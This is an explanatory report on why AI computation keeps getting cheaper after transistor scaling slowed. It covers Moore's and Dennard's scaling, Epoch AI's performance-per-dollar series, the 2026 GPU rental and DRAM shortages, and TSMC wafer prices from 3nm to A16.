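# Hardware cost trends after transistor scaling slows: experience curves, parallel workloads and specialised AI chips

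## Background: transistors, chips and the price of a computation

The price of a computation is the money needed to have a computer carry out a given number of arithmetic operations. It has fallen for as long as computers have existed. From the 1960s to the early 2000s, most of the fall came from manufacturers making transistors, the tiny switches inside a chip, smaller. The same piece of silicon then held more switches, and each switch worked faster on less energy. New chips still hold more transistors, but a single transistor is now barely faster than its predecessor and no longer cheaper. Even so, the amount of computation a dollar buys for artificial intelligence (AI) keeps rising quickly. This may be partly because factories make chips more cheaply as they gain experience, partly because AI work can use almost any number of transistors at once, and partly because engineers design chips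 for that work alone.

### Transistors, wafers and process nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. On represents 1 and off represents 0. A few transistors can check whether two inputs are both 1, and thousands can multiply two numbers. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them.

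Factories make chips on wafers, discs of silicon that usually measure 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the process. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned plate called a photomask, etches the pattern into the material underneath, and repeats this for the next layer. The process takes hundreds of steps. A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, and the ones that pass their tests go into protective packages. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Because each step treats the entire wafer, its cost has historically depended little on how many transistors the pattern contains, so shrinking transistors to fit more on a wafer made each one much cheaper.

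A process node, such as "3nm", is a generation of this manufacturing technology. The 2026 edition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review points out that for at least a decade node names have been labels for generations of denser circuits, and the number doesn't match the size of any feature on the chip.

### CPUs, GPUs, FPGAs and specialised chips

A central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in a laptop or server. It runs a program's instructions largely in order and uses many of its transistors to speed up that single sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires much the same calculation for every pixel. The arithmetic in AI models is similarly repetitive.

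A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose internal connections can be reprogrammed after manufacture, as ASU News' *AI is outgrowing its hardware* (2026) explains. The user can therefore turn one chip into a different circuit for each job, but the programmable wiring takes up area that a fixed circuit could use for arithmetic.

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), or specialised chip, has a fixed circuit for one application or family of applications. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are examples for AI. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) includes a comparison of chips from around the turn of the century, in which ASICs were roughly a thousand times as energy-efficient as general-purpose processors, partly because they passed each result straight to the next arithmetic unit instead of storing it in memory. However, the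 buyer or maker has to pay for the design before the first unit ships. The council's committee put this cost at $20–50 million for a typical ASIC of the time, too much for most markets.

The categories overlap in practice. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs now contain units for the same matrix operations as a TPU, but also keep features for unrelated work such as genomics. *AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that AI chips of every kind save transistors by calculating with less precise numbers. A chip's speed therefore depends on the number format, and a figure in FLOP/s (floating-point operations, meaning additions or multiplications, per second) is hard to interpret without knowing whether the numbers have 32 bits, 16 or fewer.

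### What Moore claimed

In 1965 a trade magazine asked Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of his industry. His forecast differed somewhat from what people now call Moore's law. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) considered how many components a manufacturer should put on one circuit to make each as cheap as possible. When a circuit has very few components, they share the cost of the silicon and the package, so adding more lowers the cost per component almost in proportion. When it has very many, a defect becomes likely and yield drops, so the cost per component rises and is lowest at some number in between.

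In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year and forecast that it would keep doing so for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall by nine-tenths within five years. His evidence was thin, consisting of a few Fairchild products, from a single transistor in 1959 to a laboratory device with about 60 components.

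The forecast held up anyway. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", chiefly eliminating space on the chip that held no components. The newest memory chips had almost no wasted space left, so Moore concluded that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

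The annual doubling slowed at once. Moore (2006) recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* that he had counted on a new type of memory chip to sustain it for a few more years, but the chip failed commercially because stray radiation wiped its contents. He also insists that the law "is really about economics". The popular version, a doubling of transistors every two years, omits the cost minimum that the original was about. This difference matters now that density and cost no longer improve together.

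### Dennard scaling and why it stopped

Cheap transistors would have been of limited use if they had melted the chip. Moore raised the heat problem in 1965 and answered that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit of area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out the rules under which this is true. Take a scaling factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation:

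- Divide every dimension of the transistor by κ, including the thickness of its insulating layer. Its area falls by κ², or about half, so twice as many fit.
- Divide the voltage by κ as well. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the device behaves as before.
- Capacitance, the charge that a circuit must store per volt in order to switch, also falls by κ. Each transistor switches κ times faster.
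- The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. It falls by κ × κ², or κ³, a factor of about 2.7.

Power per area is the number of transistors per area, times the energy per switch, times the switches per second. Scaling multiplies these by κ², 1/κ³ and κ respectively, so power per area stays the same. Each generation could therefore hold twice as many transistors and run them 1.4 times faster without getting hotter. Dennard and colleagues checked the rules on real devices whose insulating layers differed fivefold in thickness, and the measured curves looked much alike once they rescaled the axes.

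They also found one property that does not scale. A transistor never turns off completely, because electrons have a range of thermal energies and a few always have enough to leak across the barrier meant to stop them. According to the National Research Council committee, leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that designers take off the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, where leakage was negligible. Halving that to 400 multiplies the leakage by ten thousand. Shrinking the transistor does not help, because the range of energies depends on temperature, not size.

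By the early 2000s the leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power, so thresholds stopped falling. The supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold or the transistor becomes slow, so it stopped falling too. In 2005 Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, dated the change to the 130nm node. The arithmetic for one generation then looks quite different:

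| Change over one generation (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per area at full speed | unchanged | × 2 |

During the 1990s, designers raised clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second) faster than transistors were improving, by cutting the work into ever shorter steps. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that clock speed doubled with each generation and that power per area rose thirtyfold over about two decades. Air cooling can handle only around 130 watts per chip. In 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes the cancellations to this power limit. Clock speeds levelled off at around 4 GHz.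 The speed of a single processor had been growing by more than 50% a year, but it grew much more slowly after 2004.

Transistor counts kept rising, though. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares an Intel Pentium 4 from 2004, with about 125 million transistors, to a Core i7 from 2014, with about 1.4 billion. The later chip's clock was only marginally faster. Its extra transistors went largely into four processor cores and built-in graphics, which help only when software can split its work.

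### Four different "ends of Moore's law"

"The end of Moore's law" can refer to any of four events, which happened at different times. Clock speed went flat around 2004. Gains in energy efficiency slowed but did not stop at about the same time, and for the same reason. Voltage had stopped falling, so only smaller capacitance still saved energy.

The cost of a transistor stopped falling some years later. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025) places the levelling-off around 2012, and Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, puts it in 2011, at the 28nm node. Sources disagree more about what followed. Constantin reports that costs have risen since then, while Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, finds that they stayed roughly flat, with marginal improvement, through the 3nm generation and increased outright only at 2nm. The Stanford curve cannot settle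 the disagreement because it comes from a 2019 industry talk. None of the three sources reports a decline like the earlier one, so by Moore's original criterion of cost, his law ended when transistor costs levelled off.

Density scaling has lasted the longest. *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025) reports that density doubled about every two years until roughly 2017, although the 14nm and 10nm generations took longer because they needed more complex processing and more photomask steps. Density is still rising, but more slowly.

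### Computation per dollar as a product

A simple identity keeps these developments apart:

**Computation per dollar = (operations per second per transistor) × (transistors per area) × (area per dollar)**

The equation is true by definition, because transistors and area cancel, but it helps keep track of each factor's contribution. For example, a hypothetical AI chip with roughly realistic round numbers has 100 million transistors per mm², an area of 800 mm² and a purchase price of $20,000. In a 16-bit number format, each transistor contributes 10,000 operations per second. A dollar buys 0.04 mm² of this chip, so the equation gives 10,000 × 100 million × 0.04, or 40 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Calculating from the whole chip gives the same answer, since its 80 billion transistors perform 800 trillion operations per second, and dividing by $20,000 yields 40 billion.

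Now suppose that a new node doubles the transistor density but also doubles the price of each mm². A dollar then buys half the area with twice as many transistors per mm², so the cost per transistor stays flat and the buyer gains nothing. Any further improvement has to come from getting more operations out of each transistor or from making the area cheaper.

For most of the industry's history, the price of chips per unit area hardly changed. Moore liked to say that chipmakers sell real estate, and that the price had stayed near a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. That is about 25 cents per mm², though microprocessors sold for about twice as much in the mid-2000s. The large fall in the price of computing therefore came from increases in density and speed. More recently, the manufacturing cost per unit area has been rising.

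Energy use can limit how many operations each transistor performs. If transistor density doubles but the energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.4, running every transistor at the old clock speed takes about 1.4 times as much power per unit area. A chip that cannot shed the extra heat has to slow down or leave some circuits idle, known as dark silicon. Better cooling or a design that needs fewer switches per operation eases this limit.

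Area per dollar can also differ severalfold for the same chip, depending on whether it is calculated from the purchase price or the production cost. The purchase price includes memory, packaging, a share of the design cost and the seller's profit, whereas the production cost leaves out the profit and often the design cost.

### From the price of a chip to the full cost of a computation

Chips also consume electricity, wear out or become obsolete, and spend much of their time waiting for data. Counting all of that gives the cost of an operation that the chip actually performs:

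**Cost per operation = (purchase price + power × lifetime × electricity price) ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × lifetime)**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The National Research Council committee criticised peak figures, describing them as "a computer's speed when it is doing nothing". Constantin put utilisation in AI training at 30 to 75% in 2023. It is below 100% because processors wait for memory and for one another, and it tends to drop as more processors work together.

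Suppose the imaginary chip runs for four years at 40% utilisation and draws one kilowatt throughout, roughly the heat output that the Stanford review gives for a modern GPU. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $3,500, which brings the total to $23,500. Over four years the chip performs about 4 × 10²² operations, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. Servers, networking, buildings and staff would add to the total. Doubling the utilisation would double the operations per dollar. A longer life would also help, but only until a newer chip can do the same work for less than the old one costs to run.

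Electricity is 15% of the total here, but its share would grow if chips became much cheaper. If the purchase price fell tenfold, to $2,000, and nothing else changed, the total would fall to $5,500, nearly two-thirds of it electricity. A dollar would then buy only about 4.3 times as many operations as before.

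## How fast AI computation has become cheaper

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more peak performance each year. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate uses purchase prices in constant 2025 dollars. In 2026, however, a shortage pushed up the hourly price of renting chips that were already on the market.

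### Epoch AI's 2026 series

For each quarter from early 2023 to late 2025, Epoch divides the combined performance of the chips sold by the total amount that buyers paid for them:

**Performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)**

The calculation covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. It weights each chip by the money spent on it, so Nvidia's products dominate the average.

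Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip doesn't score higher merely for using narrower numbers. Nvidia's H100, the best-selling AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both work out to about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. This measure can understate the practical gain from narrower numbers, because someone whose AI model works equally well with 8 bits gets twice as many operations per second as with 16 bits.

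By this measure, a dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to all 12 quarters gives the 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Using only the first and last quarters would give about 40%. The growth was far from steady, as averages worked out from Epoch's chip-by-chip figures make clear:

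| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell chips | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Epoch estimates that computation per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year once Blackwell chips made up most of the spending. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 and includes the GB200 and GB300.

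The jump comes partly from the method. Epoch assigns each chip a single price for its whole sales run, except the H100, whose assumed price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The average therefore rises mainly when buyers switch to a better chip. By late 2025 most had switched, and the average rose only about 2% between the third and fourth quarters. The three years of data cover essentially one change of chip generation, so 49% is an unreliable estimate of the long-run rate.

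### From the P100 to the GB300

A comparison over a longer period depends less on the timing of one product launch. Nvidia released the P100 in 2016 and the GB300 in 2025. Epoch finds that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Using Epoch's unrounded figures, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in a little more than nine years. That is about 47% a year, close to the rate in the quarterly series.

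Number formats still account for some of this gain. In 16-bit arithmetic, the P100 performs 19 trillion operations per second and the GB300 generation 2,500 trillion, about 130 times as many, according to Epoch AI's hardware data. The newer chip's price is 5.5 times as high, so computation per dollar rose by a factor of 24, or 40% a year. The rest of the gain probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which the newest chip performs more than four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying by the number of bits corrects only for a fourfold speedup.

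Gains from smaller number formats may be running out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little or no further.

### Earlier estimates and why they differ

In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Earlier estimates for GPUs ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, often from much smaller samples. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a doubling time of 2.1 years for chips that researchers had used in notable machine-learning (ML) experiments.

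| Estimate | Chips | Arithmetic | Doubling time in years (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, all GPUs | 470 | 32-bit | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| 2022, GPUs used for ML | 26 | 32-bit | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| 2022, best value each month | 57 | 32-bit | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| 2023, ML chips | 33 | 32-bit | 2.1 (1.6–2.9) | 39% |
| 2026, weighted by spending | 24 | operations × bits | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 49% |

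The ranges are 95% intervals for 2022 and 90% intervals for the later years.

Much of the difference could come from the number format. Counting 32-bit operations ignores tensor cores, the circuits for matrix multiplication that Nvidia added to its GPUs from 2017. On the H100, they make 16-bit arithmetic about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The choice of format can also reverse a ranking. In the 2023 data, an AMD gaming card offered the most 32-bit operations per dollar, but when both cards used 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar.

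The samples also differ. Most of the 470 GPUs were ordinary graphics cards, and each model counted once regardless of how many units it sold. In 2022 Epoch suspected that the GPUs used for ML had improved faster partly because laboratories had started buying better cards. The 2026 average also shifts when buyers change what they purchase, even if the technology has not improved.

Finally, the series use different kinds of price. The 2023 estimate used release prices where possible. For chips available only for rent, it used Google Cloud's rental rate minus an assumed 40% profit margin. The 2026 series uses selling prices for Nvidia, which include a large margin, but procurement costs for Google and Amazon. This makes their TPU and Trainium chips look cheaper by comparison. If Nvidia cut its margin, performance per dollar would rise without any technical change.

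The ranges for AI chips overlap, so these figures are weak evidence that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's overview of November 2026 still gives a doubling about every 2.5 years, and the announcement of its hardware database put the gain for leading chips at 30% a year. A gain of 30% to 50% a year seems a fair summary for purchase prices.

More transistors explain only part of that. According to the 2023 report, transistor counts on ML chips doubled every 2.9 years and clock speeds hardly changed, while 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years. So operations per transistor must have grown by about 6% a year, even without counting the tensor cores.

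All of these series also measure peak arithmetic, which only roughly indicates how well a chip runs a trained model. Epoch AI has since built an index that includes memory and communication. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Energy efficiency

Electricity is the other hardware cost in the formula for the full cost of an operation. Epoch's overview reports that computation per watt in leading chips grows by about 40% a year and also that it doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years, while doubling every 2.7 years means growth of about 29% a year.

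The overview seems to have combined two separate estimates. The 40% matches Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which gives a two-year doubling time for the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs in 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic. The 2.7 years matches the 2023 report's doubling time for general GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic. That report gives a longer doubling time of 3.0 years for ML chips.

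The 40% figure is more relevant to AI because it is based on the arithmetic these chips are built for, but it may be slightly high. In the overview's own example, Nvidia's B200 from 2024 performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of about 32% a year.

If computation per dollar grows by 49% a year and computation per watt by 32 to 40%, a dollar's worth of new chips draws 6 to 13% more power than a dollar's worth bought a year earlier. Electricity would then slowly become a larger share of total cost. Epoch describes watts per dollar as roughly flat, which is plausible given the uncertainty in both trends.

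### What renters paid in 2026

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour. The rent has to cover the chip, the server, the electricity and the building, but in a shortage it also depends on how much other customers are willing to pay.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year rental contracts for the H100 through a monthly survey of more than 100 providers and buyers. Before late 2025, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop considerably as the more cost-effective Blackwell chips arrived. The rent fell to $1.70 per hour in October 2025, but by March 2026 it was back up to $2.35, so a dollar of rent bought 28% less computation than five months before. At $2.35, a year's rent is about $20,600, not far below the $26,000 that Epoch assumes as the chip's purchase price in 2025.

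Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives two indexes of B200 rental prices for the three months to early December. The index from the data provider Ornn rose from $6.38 to $8.92 per hour, and SemiAnalysis' index rose from $5.52 to $6.62. The indexes differ enough that any single figure may be imprecise, but both rose by about a fifth or more.

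Posted prices make it possible to compare generations at one point in time. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, gives the median on-demand rates for November 2026. Combining these with Epoch's peak speeds in 16-bit tensor-core arithmetic gives the computation that a dollar of rent could buy at full utilisation:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Posted rent per hour | Operations per dollar of rent |
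|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 310 | $1.94 | 0.58 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | $3.92 | 0.91 × 10¹⁸ |
| B200 (2024) | 2,200 | $7.99 | 0.99 × 10¹⁸ |
| B300 (2025) | 2,500 | $9.32 | 0.97 × 10¹⁸ |

A renter who moved from an H100 to a B200 got more than twice the speed but only about 9% more computation per dollar. The calculation is rough, because the H100 listings include slower versions of the chip and large customers negotiate lower rates. It also leaves out the B200's advantages in memory and 4-bit arithmetic. Still, it suggests that owners of Blackwell chips kept most of the improvement in 16-bit computation per dollar rather than passing it on to renters.

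Sarı's index for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 per hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. It probably rose partly because more expensive models joined the group. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose less, from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell.

Rising memory prices were one cause of the shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that contract prices for two common types of DRAM, the working memory of computers, were on track to reach four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. As a result, some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations, so fewer chips were available to rent as demand grew.

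The memory shortage lasted all year. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. This implies that average prices rose about 4.5-fold, if the mix of products stayed similar. For the fourth quarter, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) cites a forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise another 10–15%. Price rises were slowing, but *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the following two to three quarters.

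Memory prices now add a lot to the cost of a data centre. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Epoch's price series leaves out nearly all of this because it stops at the end of 2025 and covers only the chip module, not the rest of the server.

The shortage showed some signs of easing by the end of the year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes SpaceX cutting its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 per hour, although $11 is still above the posted medians. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect that some developers had committed to more servers than they could use. These are individual reports, and the B200 indexes had not started to fall by early December. The shortage therefore raised the price of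 computation for renters in 2026, even though the chips had improved.

### Hardware and software

Most people who use AI pay for a model's output and not for arithmetic. That price also falls when developers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how quickly it fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens (word fragments) that it read and wrote during a standard test by the lowest listed price per token. They then fitted this equation:

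**log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (test score) + β₂ × time**

The score enters on a logistic scale because it cannot exceed 100%. β₂ gives the change in price over time for a fixed score. Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than their predecessors, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on a science test and 11.7 a year on a mathematics test. The factor was 4.7 on a software-engineering test, but that estimate is based on only 13 data points and its uncertainty range includes no decline.

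Better hardware accounts for only a small part of this, and competition between AI companies for another. To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Their prices fell by a factor of 4.6 to 4.7 a year. The researchers divided this by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a factor of about 3.2 that they attribute to better algorithms.

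The 1.43 appears to come from misreading Epoch's 30% a year as a fall in cost, which would mean 43% more computation per dollar. Epoch's figure was 30% more computation per dollar. Correcting this raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.6, while using the newer figure of 49% lowers it to 3.1. In either case, software improved much faster than hardware.

The selection of models is a more serious weakness. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model and not just the best offers, the yearly decline on the science test shrank to a factor of 1.2, with a range that included no decline. The larger factors therefore describe the decline a buyer could get by always switching to the best offer.

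Software improvements seem to have more than offset the effect of the hardware shortage on token prices in 2026. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions that year. Rents rose, so token prices must have fallen. But cheaper tokens do not guarantee a smaller bill. In the data from 2024 and 2025, the cost of running the highest-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning before answering.

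## What a transistor costs to make

Factories charge by the wafer, so the cost of a transistor depends on the price of a wafer and on how many working transistors come out of it:

**Cost per transistor = wafer price ÷ (usable chips per wafer × yield × transistors per chip)**

The wafer price includes the factory's profit, so the formula gives what a transistor costs a chip designer such as Nvidia, which has no factories, rather than what the factory spends to make it. Most of the prices below are TSMC's, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips for other firms. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so these figures come from customers, suppliers and analysts, and they conflict.

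### Chip area and defects

Chips are rectangles and wafers are round, so some chips at the edge are incomplete. For a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area A, a common approximation is:

**Chips per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

The number of complete chips on a wafer is the wafer's area divided by the chip's area, minus the incomplete chips at the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 640 chips of 100 mm², which use 91% of its area, but only 64 chips of 800 mm², which use 72%.

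Large chips are also more likely to have a defect, such as a speck of dust or a broken line. If defects land at random and a single one ruins a chip, the yield is e^(−A × D), where D is the number of defects per unit area. At an assumed 0.1 defects per cm², 90% of the small chips work but only 45% of the large ones. With a $26,000 wafer and 200 million transistors per mm², a billion working transistors then cost about $2.25 on small chips and $5.65 on large ones.

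Most AI chips are large, but their designers avoid much of this loss by including spare arithmetic units and switching off the faulty ones. Nvidia, for example, enables at most 132 of the 144 groups of units on an H100.

Yield usually improves as a factory gains practice with a node. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites reports that TSMC's 2nm yield reached 60% in 2024 and that a memory test chip passed 90% by mid-2025. These figures may refer to chips of different sizes, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much yield improved. For any one chip, though, raising yield from 60% to 90% would cut the cost per working transistor by a third.

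### Why wafers have become more expensive

Newer nodes need more process steps and more expensive machines. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, from Tom's Hardware, puts the price of one machine at about $200 million, and a later article from the same site puts it at around $235 million.

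Suppose a factory spreads the price of a $200 million lithography machine over five years, and the machine exposes a million wafers a year. Each exposure then costs $40, so a wafer with 20 EUV layers would need $800 of machine time, excluding the light source's electricity, maintenance and photomasks. That is a small part of the price of a $26,000 wafer, so the lithography machines alone can't explain it.

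The cost of the whole factory matters more. Tom's Hardware gives $20–30 billion for a leading-edge plant. Recovering the cost of a hypothetical $25 billion factory over five years would add about $8,300 to the cost of each wafer if it processed 50,000 wafers a month, and $16,700 if it processed half that number. After five years, this part of the cost would largely disappear.

Cost also depends on location. *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026), a series from the analysis firm TechInsights, compares wafer costs in Arizona and Taiwan and examines the effects of location, factory size and depreciation separately. AMD has said that its chips from Arizona cost 5–20% more than equivalent ones from Taiwan.

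Manufacturers can also save money by removing steps. SemiAnalysis notes that N3E, a relaxed version of TSMC's 3nm process, needs fewer EUV exposures than the original. TSMC also offers N3C and N4C, versions of its 3nm and 4nm processes with simplified manufacturing.

### From 3nm to 2nm

For two chips with the same area and yield, most of the formula cancels:

**Relative cost per transistor = (new wafer price ÷ old wafer price) ÷ (new density ÷ old density)**

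TSMC advertises about 15% more density at 2nm than at 3nm for a chip that mixes logic, memory and other circuits. Wafer prices are less certain. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites two sets of estimates. The trade magazine EE Times put a 3nm wafer at around $20,000 and a 2nm wafer at $30,000 or more. Investor.com, citing supply-chain sources, put 3nm at $25,000–27,000 and 2nm at roughly $30,000.

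If a 3nm wafer costs $20,000, moving to 2nm raises the wafer price by 50% and the cost per transistor by 30% (1.5 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30). If a 3nm wafer costs $26,000, the wafer price rises by 15% and the cost per transistor stays flat. Other reports widen the range of estimates. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* cites an estimate of $18,000–20,000 for a 3nm wafer, and PhoneArena suggests that a 2nm wafer might cost only $22,000–24,000.

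| Account | 3nm wafer | 2nm wafer | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HWCooling | $18,000–20,000 | $30,000 | +30% to +45% |
| EE Times | $20,000 | $30,000 | +30% |
| Investor.com | $25,000–27,000 | $30,000 | −3% to +4% |
| PhoneArena | $20,000 | $22,000–24,000 | −4% to +4% |

PhoneArena's figure is probably a mistake. The article applies Investor.com's 10–20% increase to EE Times's lower 3nm price, although it later gives Investor.com's own starting price of $25,000–27,000.

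董's August 2026 article, *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, gives the best recent figure. A 2nm wafer starts at $30,000, 10–20% more than a 3nm wafer, so the cost per transistor is roughly the same at both nodes.

The lower 3nm prices may be older, since TSMC has raised its prices repeatedly. In that case both results are correct, and a designer choosing between the nodes in 2026 pays about the same per transistor at either, but roughly 30% more than a 3nm transistor cost when a wafer was $20,000. Yield could still make 2nm more expensive, because the process is newer. If printed transistors cost the same at both nodes, but 70% of chips worked at 2nm and 80% at 3nm, a working transistor would cost 14% more at 2nm.

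### Prices in 2027 and the next node

Sources agree that wafers are getting more expensive but disagree on when and by how much. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that increases of roughly 5–10% had already begun by mid-2026. 董 reports increases of up to 15% on certain 3nm processes in the second half of the year. Nikkei, as cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026), reported that TSMC would wait until 2027, with basic increases of 5–10% plus a 10–15% surcharge on high-performance computing orders above a customer's committed volume.

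Later reports give higher wafer prices. 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) describes a further price increase of 6–8% on the most advanced wafers in early 2027, on top of the 10–20% TSMC had already decided on. If both applied in full, a $30,000 wafer would cost about $35,000–39,000. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that manufacturers have told chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20%. If prices rise by the same percentage at every node, all transistors will cost more, but the cost of 2nm relative to 3nm will not change.

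TSMC's next node is A16, or 1.6nm. HWCooling and Sims both report a 2025 rumour that a wafer could cost up to $45,000. At that price, density would have to rise by 50% over 2nm to keep the cost per transistor flat. This is unlikely, because A16 uses the 2nm design rules and mainly moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. If density rose by 10%, each transistor would cost 36% more than at 2nm. Buyers would be paying for chips that, according to PhoneArena, are 8–10% faster or use 15–20% less power at the same speed.

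TSMC is more optimistic about the node after that in its 2025 annual report. It says A14, due to enter volume production in 2028, will improve cost as well as speed, power and density compared with 2nm. TSMC doesn't specify whether this means a lower cost per transistor, and it has an interest in selling the new node.

### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28nm?

The claim that the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28nm goes back at least to 2014, when Zvi Or-Bach presented an analysis showing this. He ran MonolithIC 3D, a company that develops stacked chips as an alternative to further shrinking. Tom's Hardware reports that Milind Shah of Google later presented a similar finding at IEDM, a conference on electronic devices. Shah compared the cost of 100 million gates (small logic circuits) across nodes and found that it had stayed flat or risen since TSMC began mass production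 at 28nm in 2012. Before that, each generation had cut the cost by about 30%.

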